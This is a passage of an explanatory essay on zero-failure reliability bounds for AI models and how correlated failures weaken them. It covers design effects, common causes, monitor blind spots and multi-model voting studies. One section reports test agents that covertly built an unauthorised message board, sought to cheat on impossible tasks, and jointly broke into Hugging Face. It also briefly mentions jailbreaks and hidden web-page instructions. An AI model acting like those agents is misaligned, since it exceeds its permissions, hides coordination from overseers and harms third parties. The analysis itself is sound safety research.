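# Independence and stationarity assumptions in reliability claims about AI models

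## What a reliability bound says and what it assumes

A reliability claim is a numerical claim about how often a system fails in use. Engineers make such claims about railway signals and the protection systems of nuclear power plants, doctors make them about operations and drugs, and developers and regulators have begun to make them about AI models. The evidence is often a long stretch of use without failures. This cannot show that the system never fails, but a standard statistical formula gives an upper limit on how often it does. The formula assumes that one use does not affect another, and that the system and the ways people use it stay the same. Some machines come close to meeting these conditions. AI models are a harder case because many people use the same weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine a model's behaviour) at once, for purposes that change from month to month,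 while the developer keeps revising the product.

A *session* is one use of the system, counted as one trial. Reliability engineers call this a "demand". An *incident* is a session in which the failure covered by the claim occurs. The *failure probability*, p, is the chance that a session drawn from actual use is an incident. A *clean record* is a run of n sessions in which nobody found an incident.

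These definitions let whoever makes the claim choose what counts as a failure and what counts as a session. A record with no deleted databases is no evidence about leaked passwords. A session may be a single question or an agent's whole night of work, and a developer who counts every message as a session gets a larger n, and a smaller-looking p, from the same history.

### The zero-failure bound

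Suppose that sessions are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the probabilities for any other, and that each ends in an incident with probability p. One session passes without incident with probability 1 − p, two with probability (1 − p)², and n with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean record is nearly impossible. To get a bound, ask how large p can be before the record becomes too improbable to accept. Convention puts that point at 5%:

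(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 2.996/n, or about 3/n. This is the *zero-failure bound*, which medical statisticians call the rule of three. Other confidence levels change only the numerator, to 4.61 for 99% and 6.91 for 99.9%.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to sets of harmful prompts such as AdvBench, which has 520. If a model refuses all 520, the exact upper bound on its harm rate for such prompts is 0.57%. A tester who wants at most a 5% risk of passing a model with a 1% harm rate needs to test 299 prompts and get no harmful responses.

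Suppose an assistant handles 30,000 sessions a day and has no incidents in 100 days. After those 3,000,000 sessions, p is at most about 3/3,000,000, or one in a million. An assistant exactly at that limit would still produce an incident about every 33 days. It would average three incidents over 100 days, and the chance of seeing none is the 5% from which the derivation started. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take three billion sessions without an incident, or about 274 years at the same traffic.

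### What the 95% refers to

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain the usual meaning of such a bound: if the software's failure probability is worse than the bound, it has at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests. The percentage describes the procedure over repeated use. The calculation does not show that there is a 95% probability that p is below one in a million.

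Suppose a hundred developers each run an assistant for 3,000,000 sessions, and each assistant's true failure probability is just over one in a million. About ninety-five developers see at least one failure and make no claim. About five see none and claim that their assistant's failure probability is at most one in a million. All five claims are false, although every developer followed the procedure correctly. If the assistants had been a thousand times safer, nearly all the developers would have seen no failures, and every claim would have been true. The share of claims that are true therefore depends on how safe the systems were to begin with, and the bound contains no information about that.

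A developer using the zero-failure bound need not fix n in advance, and can quote an updated limit of 3/n every day until the first incident. If the true failure probability is p, the quoted limit becomes false only once n passes 3/p, and the chance of getting that far with no incidents is at most 5%. The chance of ever quoting a false limit is therefore also at most 5%. This guarantee ends with the first incident. A developer who then restarts the count and quotes only the sessions "since the last incident" has a new 5% chance of error after every incident, and will eventually have an incident-free run long enough to produce a false limit. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder problem of a tester who finds failures, deals with them and continues testing. It gives an upper limit on the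 chance that the next session shows a new kind of failure, and the limit holds whenever the tester decides to stop.

### Starting from a prior

To calculate the probability that p is small, an assessor has to state what they believed about p before seeing the record. Bayesian statistics represents that belief as a prior distribution over the possible values of p, then updates it on the evidence. The convenient choice here is the Beta(a, b) distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1). Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, interpret the parameters as imaginary past experience of a incidents in a + b trials. A clean record of n trials multiplies the density by (1 − p)^n, which gives another Beta distribution, Beta(a, b + n).

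With a = b = 1 the prior is uniform, so every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n trials without a failure, 95% of the probability lies below about 3/(n + 1), which for the invented assistant is again one in a million. This time, a person who really held the uniform prior can correctly say that p is below one in a million with 95% probability.

Hardly anyone should hold a uniform prior on the failure rate, because it puts half its weight on assistants that fail in more than half of all sessions. The choice of prior has unusual influence when the data contain no failures. Winkler and his co-authors give the example of a contrast agent used by radiologists. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one had caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old risk. If the assessor instead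 starts from a Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior, which has its mean at the old risk and 95% of its weight below five times that risk, the upper limit after the same 167 patients is 0.11%.

The parameter a also affects the predicted chance of future incidents after a clean record. For the invented assistant, the chance of at least one incident in the next 3,000,000 sessions, or a hundred days, is about 1 − 2^(−a), provided b is small beside n. That chance is 50% under the uniform prior, 29% under the Jeffreys prior (a standard alternative with a = b = 0.5), and 3% with the value a = 0.042 from the contrast-agent example. The prediction therefore depends heavily on what the assessor believed before the first session.

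An upper limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate, even when the aim is caution. Winkler and colleagues give the example of one of their newborn daughters, who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-positive rate gives a 1.8% probability that she has the disorder, while using the mean of an assessed Beta distribution gives 5.3%. The limit overstates the false-positive rate and so understates the probability of disease. In the same way, an assessor who uses the upper limit for an old model as its failure rate will make any replacement look better than it should.

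One can avoid choosing a prior by comparing how probable the record is under two specific values of p. Kaur does this for 520 clean prompts and finds the record 0.77 times as probable under a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 as under 1 in 2,000, where a ratio of 1 would mean no evidence. For the invented assistant, 3,000,000 clean sessions are about 4.5 times as probable if the failure probability is one in two million as if it is one in a million. They are about 1.16 times as probable at one in twenty million as at one in ten million. Below about 1/n, a clean record provides little evidence for one failure probability over another.

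### Independence, stationarity and exchangeability

The derivation raised 1 − p to the power n. That step requires the sessions to be independent and *identically distributed*, meaning that every session has the same p. Statisticians abbreviate these two conditions as *i.i.d.*

*Stationarity* and *exchangeability* are both weaker conditions than i.i.d. Stationarity means that the probability of any pattern of outcomes does not change over time, so it is the same in June as in March. Exchangeability means that every reordering of the session outcomes is equally probable, so the assessor learns nothing from the order.

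Coin tosses can be exchangeable without being independent. Suppose a coin lands heads either one time in four or three times in four, and a person who does not know which gives each possibility even odds. For that person, the first toss has a 1/2 chance of heads. If it lands heads, the coin probably favours heads, and the chance of heads on the second toss rises to 5/8, so the tosses are not independent for this person. They are still exchangeable, because heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads both have probability 3/16. For someone who knows the bias, the tosses are independent, because the first gives no information about the second.

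In the second case, from the reliability literature, Salako and Zhao use a model by the statistician Klotz. Every session has the same failure probability, but a failure changes the probability that the next session fails. Suppose half of all sessions fail and 90% of failures are followed by another failure. These probabilities stay the same over time, so the process is stationary. But two failures followed by two successes have probability 0.0405, while failure, success, failure, success has probability 0.0005. Because the order of outcomes affects the probability, the sequence is not exchangeable, and it is not independent either.

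| Sequence | Independent | Identically distributed | Stationary | Exchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin of known bias | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Coin of unknown bias | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Two coins of known, different bias, with a switch halfway | yes | no | no | no |
| Klotz sequence with clustered failures | no | yes | yes | no |

Exchangeability matters because, by de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no outcomes behaves exactly as if someone had drawn a value of p from some distribution and then run independent trials at that value. This can fail for finite sequences. If someone draws both balls from an urn that holds one red and one black, the two draws are exchangeable, but no distribution over p reproduces them.

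An assessor who thinks that the order of the sessions carries no information, and would carry none however many more there were, is already committed to acting as though there were a p, a prior over it, and independence given p. The Beta calculation follows, and the assessor does not have to believe that p is a physical property of the assistant. If the order does carry information, for example because an update came on day 60 or because incidents arrive in bursts, the theorem does not apply and the calculation needs another justification.

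It also separates two sorts of dependence. An assessor who grows more confident with each clean session is treating sessions as dependent, like tosses of the unknown coin. Without this dependence, nobody could learn anything from a record. The harmful sort is the dependence that remains after p is known, as in the Klotz sequence.

### Three premises, and a fourth to grant

For a deployed AI model, the i.i.d. assumption means that sessions are independent, the mix of use is constant, and the system is fixed. The constant-failure models in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) make much the same assumptions about self-driving cars. They treat each mile as independent of every other, and assume a "finalised" version of the car in unchanging environmental conditions.

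A reliability bound assumes that sessions are independent. The usual justification, as Salako and Zhao describe it, is that demands on the system are rare and that the software and its surroundings effectively reset between them. This fits a reactor protection system better than a chat assistant with memory, and Salako and Zhao argue that ignoring doubt about independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. What carries over from one attempt to the next can matter more than the length of the test record. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues consider an agent that must pass four stages to complete a dangerous task and that has failed all ten test runs at each stage. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports 97.5% confidence that the chance of completion is at most 1 in 100 for campaigns of up to 169 attempts.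 If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports that claim only for campaigns of up to 10 attempts.

*The mix of use is constant.* The failure probability p is an average over everything people do with the system. If one session in a thousand involves a risky task that fails one time in a thousand, and the others never fail, then p is one in a million. The bound still holds when sessions differ in risk, as long as each session is a random draw from the same mix, because every session then has the same chance of failing before it is drawn. If the proportions change, p can change too, and the bound may no longer hold.

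*The system is fixed.* The deployed system includes the model's weights, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the serving software, the environment, and the scaffold (the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, loops and permissions). A change to any of these may change p. In the extreme case, the model itself is replaced, and people fall back on the continuity argument, the inference that a new model is safe because similar earlier ones showed no serious problem.

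Of the three premises, only independence is needed for a claim about the past. If session i has its own failure probability p_i, the chance of a clean record is the product of all the factors 1 − p_i, which is never larger than (1 − p̄)^n, where p̄ is the average of the p_i. So 3/n still bounds the *average* failure probability over the invented assistant's hundred days, however much its use or software changed. Most people who cite a clean record care about day 101, and applying the bound to that day also requires the constant mix and the fixed system.

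Engineers who defend "proven in use" arguments point out that the premises need only hold approximately. According to *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015), failures from many well-tested components, each failing rarely, add up to the standard random pattern (a Poisson process) even when the components behave differently. This defence can work for a system with many separate parts, or an assistant with many different users, but only if there is no dominant influence and no considerable dependence among the sources of failure. A single model behind every session is an obvious candidate for a dominant influence.

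The fourth premise is that people notice incidents. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who find a trial with zero events to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. For robots and other physical AI systems, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists limited use, conservative operators, incomplete reporting and chance as reasons a record may show no harm. For a related reason, drug regulators' guidance advises companies against using rates from spontaneous reports to assign frequencies to side effects, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If people notice only one incident in ten, the invented assistant's record bounds p at one in 100,000 instead of one in a million. For an AI model whose failures include subtle errors or concealed actions, people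 may notice fewer than one in ten. This premise deserves its own argument, but granting it here keeps the focus on the other three, which can fail even when people notice every incident.

### What a current certification proposal states

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a procedure, modeled on aviation, by which regulators could certify AI systems statistically. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a domain of inputs, ε, within which the system must behave stably. For an emergency-braking camera, the paper takes δ from aviation's figure for catastrophic failure, 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the domain includes glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise. The developer then tests the system without access to its internals.

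The tester starts with inputs that the network classifies correctly, generates random variations of each within ε, and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each variation. If those scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to do so, the tester uses the distribution to calculate the probability that a variation causes an error. The tester then averages these probabilities over the sampled inputs and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to differ from its true value. The system passes if the resulting upper limit is at most δ. The camera case describes the procedure but gives no measured failure rate.

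Levy and Perl concede that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. For the invented assistant's 3,000,000 independent sessions without incident, it gives a 95% limit of about one in 1,400, which is about 700 times as high as the zero-failure bound. Getting the margin down to 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence would take around 2 × 10¹⁸ sampled inputs. Levy and Perl also report that language models often fail the normality test when the variations are typing errors. The formal guarantee then doesn't hold, although the estimates stayed within a percentage point of the truth in the tests they cite.

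Levy and Perl's proposal explicitly assumes that the system and its conditions of use stay materially the same as in the test. The developer must certify again whenever a material update changes the system or its domain of operation changes, and the certified rate is immediately void if conditions in use differ materially from those of the test. The formula also weights each source of failure by how often the system will meet it, so the certified rate visibly depends on a particular mix of uses. Levy and Perl never state the independence assumption in words. It is implicit in their random sampling and their use of Hoeffding's inequality, and their long list of threats to validity omits it. The tester can detect failures because they know the right answer for every input.

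Li and colleagues explicitly assume i.i.d. inputs from a fixed deployment distribution. They then relax the requirement that test tasks come from that distribution, for cases where the tester knows how the test and deployment distributions differ, but they still assume that the deployment distribution is fixed. They also allow a language model to do part of the failure labelling. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the link between test and use the "transport assumption" and note that their audit does not test it.

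Independence is a modest assumption for all these methods, because the tester can draw the inputs at random. It is harder to justify for a deployed assistant, because no one draws its sessions at random. Users arrive when they like, copy prompts from one another, and all use the same model.

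## Correlated failures across users of one model

Sessions that share a model can still fail independently. Suppose one request in a million triggers a defect in the weights, and customers choose their requests independently. Each session then fails with probability one in a million regardless of the others, and the zero-failure bound holds. Failures become dependent when many sessions also share something that varies, such as a request that thousands of people send in the same week or a tool that starts to misbehave. Because these sessions run the same weights, they tend to succeed or fail together. A fraudulent email sent to a thousand clerks fools some of them because clerks differ, but if a thousand copies of one assistant read it, nearly all of them may fall for it, or none.

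Customers supply some of the common inputs. A firm that uses the assistant to process invoices sends it similar files every day, so if one file triggers the defect, the others probably will too. The developer supplies other common inputs, such as the system prompt and tools that all sessions share. If the search tool returns a web page with hidden instructions, they enter every session that opens the page. Someone who finds a jailbreak (a wording that gets a model past its safety training) can post it on a forum, and within hours hundreds of accounts may be sending a request that nobody had sent before. Agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can also pass messages to one another, sometimes through channels no one intended. An assistant with memory can carry a problem from one session into the same user's next session.

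### Effective sample size

Survey statisticians have long dealt with a milder form of this problem. Interviewing a hundred people in one village costs less than interviewing a hundred people scattered across the country, but neighbours resemble one another, so the village interviews are weaker evidence about the country. The usual correction is the *design effect*, which *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) traces to the statistician Kish in 1965.

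The derivation is short, and *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets it out. Take a cluster of m sessions, each of which fails with probability p, and let r be the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them. Each outcome has variance p(1 − p). Each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs has covariance r · p(1 − p). Adding all of these and dividing by m² gives the variance of the cluster's observed failure rate:

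p(1 − p)/m · [1 + (m − 1)r]

If sessions were independent, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of sessions by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent sessions that would give an equally precise estimate of p. When failures are rare, r is roughly the chance that a second session in the cluster fails, given that the first one did.

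Suppose the invented assistant's 3,000,000 sessions came from 30,000 customers with 100 sessions each. Sessions from different customers are independent, but r is 0.5 among sessions from the same customer. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, which leaves about 59,000 effective sessions. The zero-failure bound rises from one in a million to about one in 20,000.

Collecting more sessions from the same customers barely helps, because a cluster's effective size can never exceed 1/r. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same items repeatedly and found that ten ratings were worth between one and two independent ones. For the most correlated model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number from 1.116 to 1.123, with a ceiling of 1.130. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports the same 1/r ceiling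 for panels of models that judge other models' answers. If every pair of the assistant's 3,000,000 sessions had a correlation of just 0.0001, all of them together would measure p no more precisely than 10,000 independent sessions.

### Rare failures

The design effect describes the variance of an observed failure rate. A record with no failures has no variation, so the developer cannot estimate r from it. The value of 0.5 has to come from elsewhere, such as near misses, milder failures that happen more often, or a guess.

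Even a correct r doesn't determine how tightly a failure-free record bounds p. The bound depends on the probability of seeing no failures, which can differ greatly between clusters with the same r. If a few customers have unusual files, and the assistant fails in half of their sessions and in nobody else's, r among a customer's sessions is about 0.5. A vulnerable customer is almost certain to see a failure within 100 sessions, so each customer amounts to one test of whether such customers exist, and the bound on p is about 3/60,000, or 50 in a million. If instead half the customers each repeat a single request a hundred times and always get the same result, while the other half each send a hundred unrelated requests, the average r is again 0.5. But the second half contributes 1,500,000 independent trials, so the bound is about two in a million, some 25 times lower.

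The first of these two cases is close to the worst that r = 0.5 allows. The chance that a count is above zero is at least the square of its mean divided by the mean of its square. For one customer's incidents, this lower bound is about 100p/50.5 when p is small, so 30,000 customers provide at least as much evidence as 30,000 × 100/50.5 ≈ 59,000 independent sessions. The formula is therefore cautious for a record with no incidents, provided that r is right and the clusters are independent of one another. Independence between clusters is the harder condition to meet when every customer uses the same model.

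### Ninety prompts and 9,000 answers

The choice of cluster matters in laboratory tests as well. Broadwater (2026) argued in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* that safety benchmarks ask each question too few times. Broadwater had each model answer 90 prompts 100 times each, for 9,000 answers per model, with the randomness setting (the "temperature") at zero. The prompts included five from each of 18 risk categories, such as fraud and privacy violations. Another model labelled the answers, and any that was not safe and coherent counted as a failure. Google's Gemma 3N E4B failed 19.5% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B 7.8%.

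Broadwater treats each answer as an independent trial, and warns that his uncertainty estimates may be too optimistic if answers are correlated. He suggests that correlation could come from the servers, for example through shared state or rate limiting. Repeated prompts are a more obvious source, because at temperature zero a model tends to give nearly the same answer each time. A prompt that gets a bad answer once will probably get a bad answer again when it is repeated.

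If the 9,000 answers were independent, the 95% margin on Gemma's figure would be about 0.8 percentage points. With r = 0.5 within each prompt, the effective sample is 178 answers and the margin is about 5.8 points. If each prompt either always failed or never did, the effective sample would be 90 and the margin 8.2 points. The ranking of the two models probably holds, since the gap of 11.7 points is about 3.3 standard errors with r = 0.5 and 2.3 if each prompt always or never failed. Broadwater also reports that the estimates stabilize after 20 to 50 answers per prompt, but they stabilize at the rate for those 90 prompts. With r = 0.5, doubling the answers from 50 to 100 per prompt adds fewer than two effective answers for estimating the rate on other prompts. His comparison of temperatures handles this properly, because it computes the margins by resampling whole prompts.

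Treating repeated answers as independent causes a larger error when the model has no failures. When a model answers 90 prompts a total of 9,000 times without failing, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 3,000 if the answers are independent, but 1 in 30 if each prompt counts once. The first figure can be right for a claim about these 90 prompts, because repeated answers fairly test how often the model fails on them. The second can be right for a claim about a new prompt, for which there are at most 90 independent trials.

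Repeating a prompt a hundred times instead of three also doesn't change the average score to expect. Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 when Broadwater took three answers per prompt, and he presents its 19.5% failure rate in the long run as something that shallow testing hides. Applying the benchmark's scoring rule to the labels from the long run gives Gemma about 0.88, so something other than the number of answers must explain much of the gap.

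### A common cause

In reliability engineering, a *common cause* is a single event or defect that makes many sessions fail together. To see how much a common cause can matter, suppose that each day, with probability q, a trigger such as a new jailbreak or a corrupted web page arrives and makes a tenth of that day's sessions fail. On other days, no sessions fail. A session drawn from actual use then fails with probability p = q/10.

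After 100 days without an incident, the hypothetical assistant has completed 3,000,000 clean sessions, but a trigger has had only 100 chances to arrive. The rule of three therefore bounds q at about 3/100 and p at about 0.003, which is 3,000 times the i.i.d. bound. An assistant at this limit would average three bad days in every hundred, with 3,000 incidents on each, and would still have about a 5% chance of no incidents in 100 days.

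The design effect gives the same answer if the developer treats each day as a cluster. The correlation within a day is about 0.1, so the design effect is about 3,000 and the effective sample is about 1,000 sessions. Clustering the same sessions by customer gave an effective sample of 59,000. The developer can't tell from a clean record which grouping is right.

More customers would not lower the trigger bound either. If traffic doubled to 60,000 sessions a day, the i.i.d. bound after 100 clean days would halve, but the trigger bound would stay at 0.003. Lowering it to one in a million would take 300,000 clean days, or about 820 years. The trigger bound does fall if each trigger reaches fewer sessions. If a trigger reached 1% of sessions instead of 10%, p would be at most 0.0003. If it reached exactly one of the day's 30,000 sessions, p would be at most 3% of 1/30,000, or one in a million,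 which is the i.i.d. bound. The i.i.d. bound in effect assumes that no single event can reach more than one session.

A trigger every 33 days may be implausible for an assistant that has passed extensive tests. That rate is only one that the record does not rule out, and an assessor may have other evidence that triggers are rarer, such as red-team results or filters that stop known attacks. The lower estimate then depends on that evidence, and another million sessions from the same hundred days would do little to support it.

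Correlation changes how failures bunch together but not their expected number, which is always the number of sessions times p. The table shows this for three versions of the invented assistant, all with a true failure probability of one in a million.

| How failures arrive | Expected incidents in 100 days | Chance of a clean 100 days | What one event does | Bound on p after a clean 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
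| Independently | 3 | 5% | one incident | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| In half the sessions of a few vulnerable customers | 3 | 94% | about 50 incidents for one customer | 1 in 20,000 |
| In a tenth of all sessions on a trigger day | 3 | 99.9% | 3,000 incidents in a day | 3 in 1,000 |

On average the three assistants do equal harm. A developer who hires staff to handle three incidents every hundred days would be well prepared for the first assistant but overwhelmed by the third on its bad day, which comes about once in 270 years. Because that day is so rare, the third assistant's record is nearly worthless as evidence. It would almost certainly be clean whether p were one in a million or ten times that. Quick detection helps with both problems. If staff can stop a trigger within an hour, and traffic is even through the day, the bad day has about 125 incidents instead of 3,000, and the bound on p after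 a clean 100 days falls to about one in 8,000.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own isolated environment, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had begun sharing an unauthorised message board on a server they could all reach. Between 8 and 13 July these agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

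The agents' failures also had a common cause that existed before the agents could communicate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These 22% of tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. METR found that the agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Most of the agents were also copies of the same model. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, names an unreleased internal model as the main one involved and attributes only about 5% of the activity to the released model GPT-5.6 Sol.

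There are 700 incidents here if we count sessions, but only one if we count causes. The larger number is relevant to harm, because several hundred agents working together did things that METR judges they could not have done alone. But it is badly misleading for estimating a rate. Suppose there were 20,000 agents. Then 700 failures make a rate of 3.5%, and the formula for independent trials gives a margin of about a quarter of a percentage point. There is no reason to expect a second run of the same evaluation to land in that range. The count might be close to zero if the agents never found one another, or in the thousands if the board formed a day earlier.

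The trigger model fits better. It has one probability that a shared board forms and another that an agent joins in once it has. The second probability was high. About 58% of the agents (700 of 1,200) joined in, and METR says that the vast majority of those using the board on the afternoon of 11 July were taking part. The evaluation contains very few observations of the first probability and hundreds of the second, though these are not independent because the agents were reading one another's messages.

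There is some evidence that the channel wasn't a single accident. OpenAI traces the first message of this kind to 12 May, during training. After an outage in early July, its engineers rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the board, and agents had set up a new one by 8 July. METR found that a different, less used board had appeared about five hours before the main one. So a channel formed several times under similar conditions, which suggests that q was not small in that setting. The setting was unusual because OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards on tasks that could be impossible, so the incident is weak evidence of how often customers' agents would do the same. But it is a clear case of sessions that were not separate, although the operator believed they were.

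### Different models, similar mistakes

If failures are correlated because users share one model, an obvious remedy is to use several. A second model could check the first, or a developer could combine the failure-free records of different models. Engineers hoped to make ordinary software more reliable in the same way, using a method called *N-version programming*. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, all the programs run on every input, and the majority determines the output. If the programs fail rarely and independently, the chance that most of them fail together is tiny.

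Knight and Leveson tested in 1986 whether independently written programs also fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the experiment. Working without communicating, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before it was run on a million random ones. The programs failed on the same cases significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

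Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems*, consider a plant with two separate shutdown programs, either of which can stop it. They call the assumption of independent failures "completely unrealistic". Some demands are harder than others for anyone who writes such a program, so different teams tend to make mistakes on the same demands even if they never meet. A particular pair of programs may still fail independently, or even tend to fail on different demands, but there is no simple way to put an upper limit on the correlation, so the assessor has to test the pair together.

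Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents in place of the programmers. They combined five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 cases. On 429 of the million random cases, two or more programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the language or the product did not remove the overlap. Many of the programs made the same mistake of drawing the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

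Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131, and 68% of all possible trios had none. The average exaggerates the benefit, because one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and any trio with two sound members outvotes it. At the 95th percentile, a single program failed 429 times and a trio failed 419 times. No trio failed more than 419 times, as one would expect if most of the remaining failures come from the shared mistake.

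A larger study reaches a similar result with weaker models. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages. On average, 65.9% of the pairs of programs for a problem failed on the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance, rising to 71.8% on edge cases such as maximum input sizes. Majority votes of three or five programs achieved 43% and 44% of the improvement that independence would have given, or about a quarter when all the programs came from one model. The chance baseline treats all tests as equally hard, so part of the measured overlap arises because some tests are harder than others. But voting cannot remove that part, which comes from the mechanism Littlewood and colleagues describe. The study also left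 out problems that nearly every model solved or failed, so its percentages describe problems of medium difficulty.

Different models tend to make the same mistakes when answering questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, against 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, against about 13%. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but one pair from Google and the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, did so in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong.

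More recent results also suggest that adding models helps little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Other papers apply the design effect directly. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages* finds that five models are worth about 1.6 independent evaluations. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that nine models from seven families are worth two effective votes on one set of 1,000 items.

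The studies disagree about whether better models fail in more similar ways. Kim and colleagues find that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies and have different architectures. Nogueira and colleagues find that stronger models have more distinctive failures, and that the least correlated pair is relatively strong. The studies use different measures. Kim and colleagues compare which wrong answers models give, while Nogueira and colleagues compare which tests the models' programs fail. Both studies cover common errors rather than anything like one-in-a-million incidents, and how far rare and dangerous failures coincide across models is unknown. The rise in overlap on edge cases is at least a reason not to assume that overlap disappears in unusual situations.

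Correlated failures affect any developer who counts incidents by having one model monitor another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. Suppose the assistant fails in one session in 1,000, and the monitor overlooked one failure in 1,000 in separate tests. Multiplying the two rates gives one unnoticed failure in a million sessions. If the monitor overlooks half of this assistant's failures because the same things mislead both models, the actual rate is one in 2,000.

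## How doubt about independence weakens a clean record

The calculations so far took the correlation between sessions as given, but a developer with a clean record rarely knows it. More often, they think sessions are probably independent but can't be sure. The zero-failure bound leaves out that doubt. Including it can change the result a great deal, and with a long enough record, each further clean session can lower the developer's confidence that the system is safe.

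### Why software failures cluster

Engineers saw software failures cluster long before AI models existed. The title of Bishop's 1993 paper on how long faulty programs survive ends with "why you can wait a long time for a big bug to fail". For example, a program might read a boiler's temperature and pressure ten times a second and set a valve. The inputs that make it set the valve wrongly form its *failure region*. Temperature and pressure change gradually, so successive readings lie close together and trace a path through the possible inputs. While the path stays outside the failure region, the program makes no mistakes, however many readings it handles. Once the path enters the region, it may stay there for hundreds of readings, and the program fails on every one.

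Failures can also cluster because one failure causes the next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2024) gives an example, credited to Strigini, in which a failed run corrupts the program's internal state and later runs start from bad data.

Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico (1994), in *Modelling correlation among successive inputs in software dependability analysis*, warned that successive runs are often not independent and that assuming they are can distort the results significantly. Several groups then modelled the runs as a *Markov chain*, in which the chance of the next outcome depends only on the current state. Chen and Mills used two states, success and failure. Bondavalli and colleagues added states for benign failures, which do harm only when they accumulate. Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000), in *Effects of Failure Correlation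 on Software in Operation*, still complained that much of the literature did not seriously address the problem.

Like the design effect, the dependence in these models can be estimated only from observed failures. A fitted model also assumes either dependence or independence, even though its users are unsure which is true.

### The Klotz model

Salako and Zhao use the older and simpler Klotz model, which also produced the earlier example of a stationary sequence with clustered failures. Klotz (1973), in *Statistical Inference in Bernoulli Trials with Dependence*, applied it to rainfall. Besides p, the model has one parameter, λ, the probability that a session fails given that the previous one failed. If λ equals p, sessions are independent. If λ is larger, failures cluster, and if it is smaller, failures and successes tend to alternate.

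These two parameters determine a, the probability that a failure follows a success. A session can fail after a failure or after a success, so p = pλ + (1 − p)a, which gives a = p(1 − λ)/(1 − p). For a clean record, the first session must succeed, with probability 1 − p, and then no failure may follow any of the next n − 1 successes. The probability of a clean record is therefore

(1 − p) · [1 − p(1 − λ)/(1 − p)]^(n−1)

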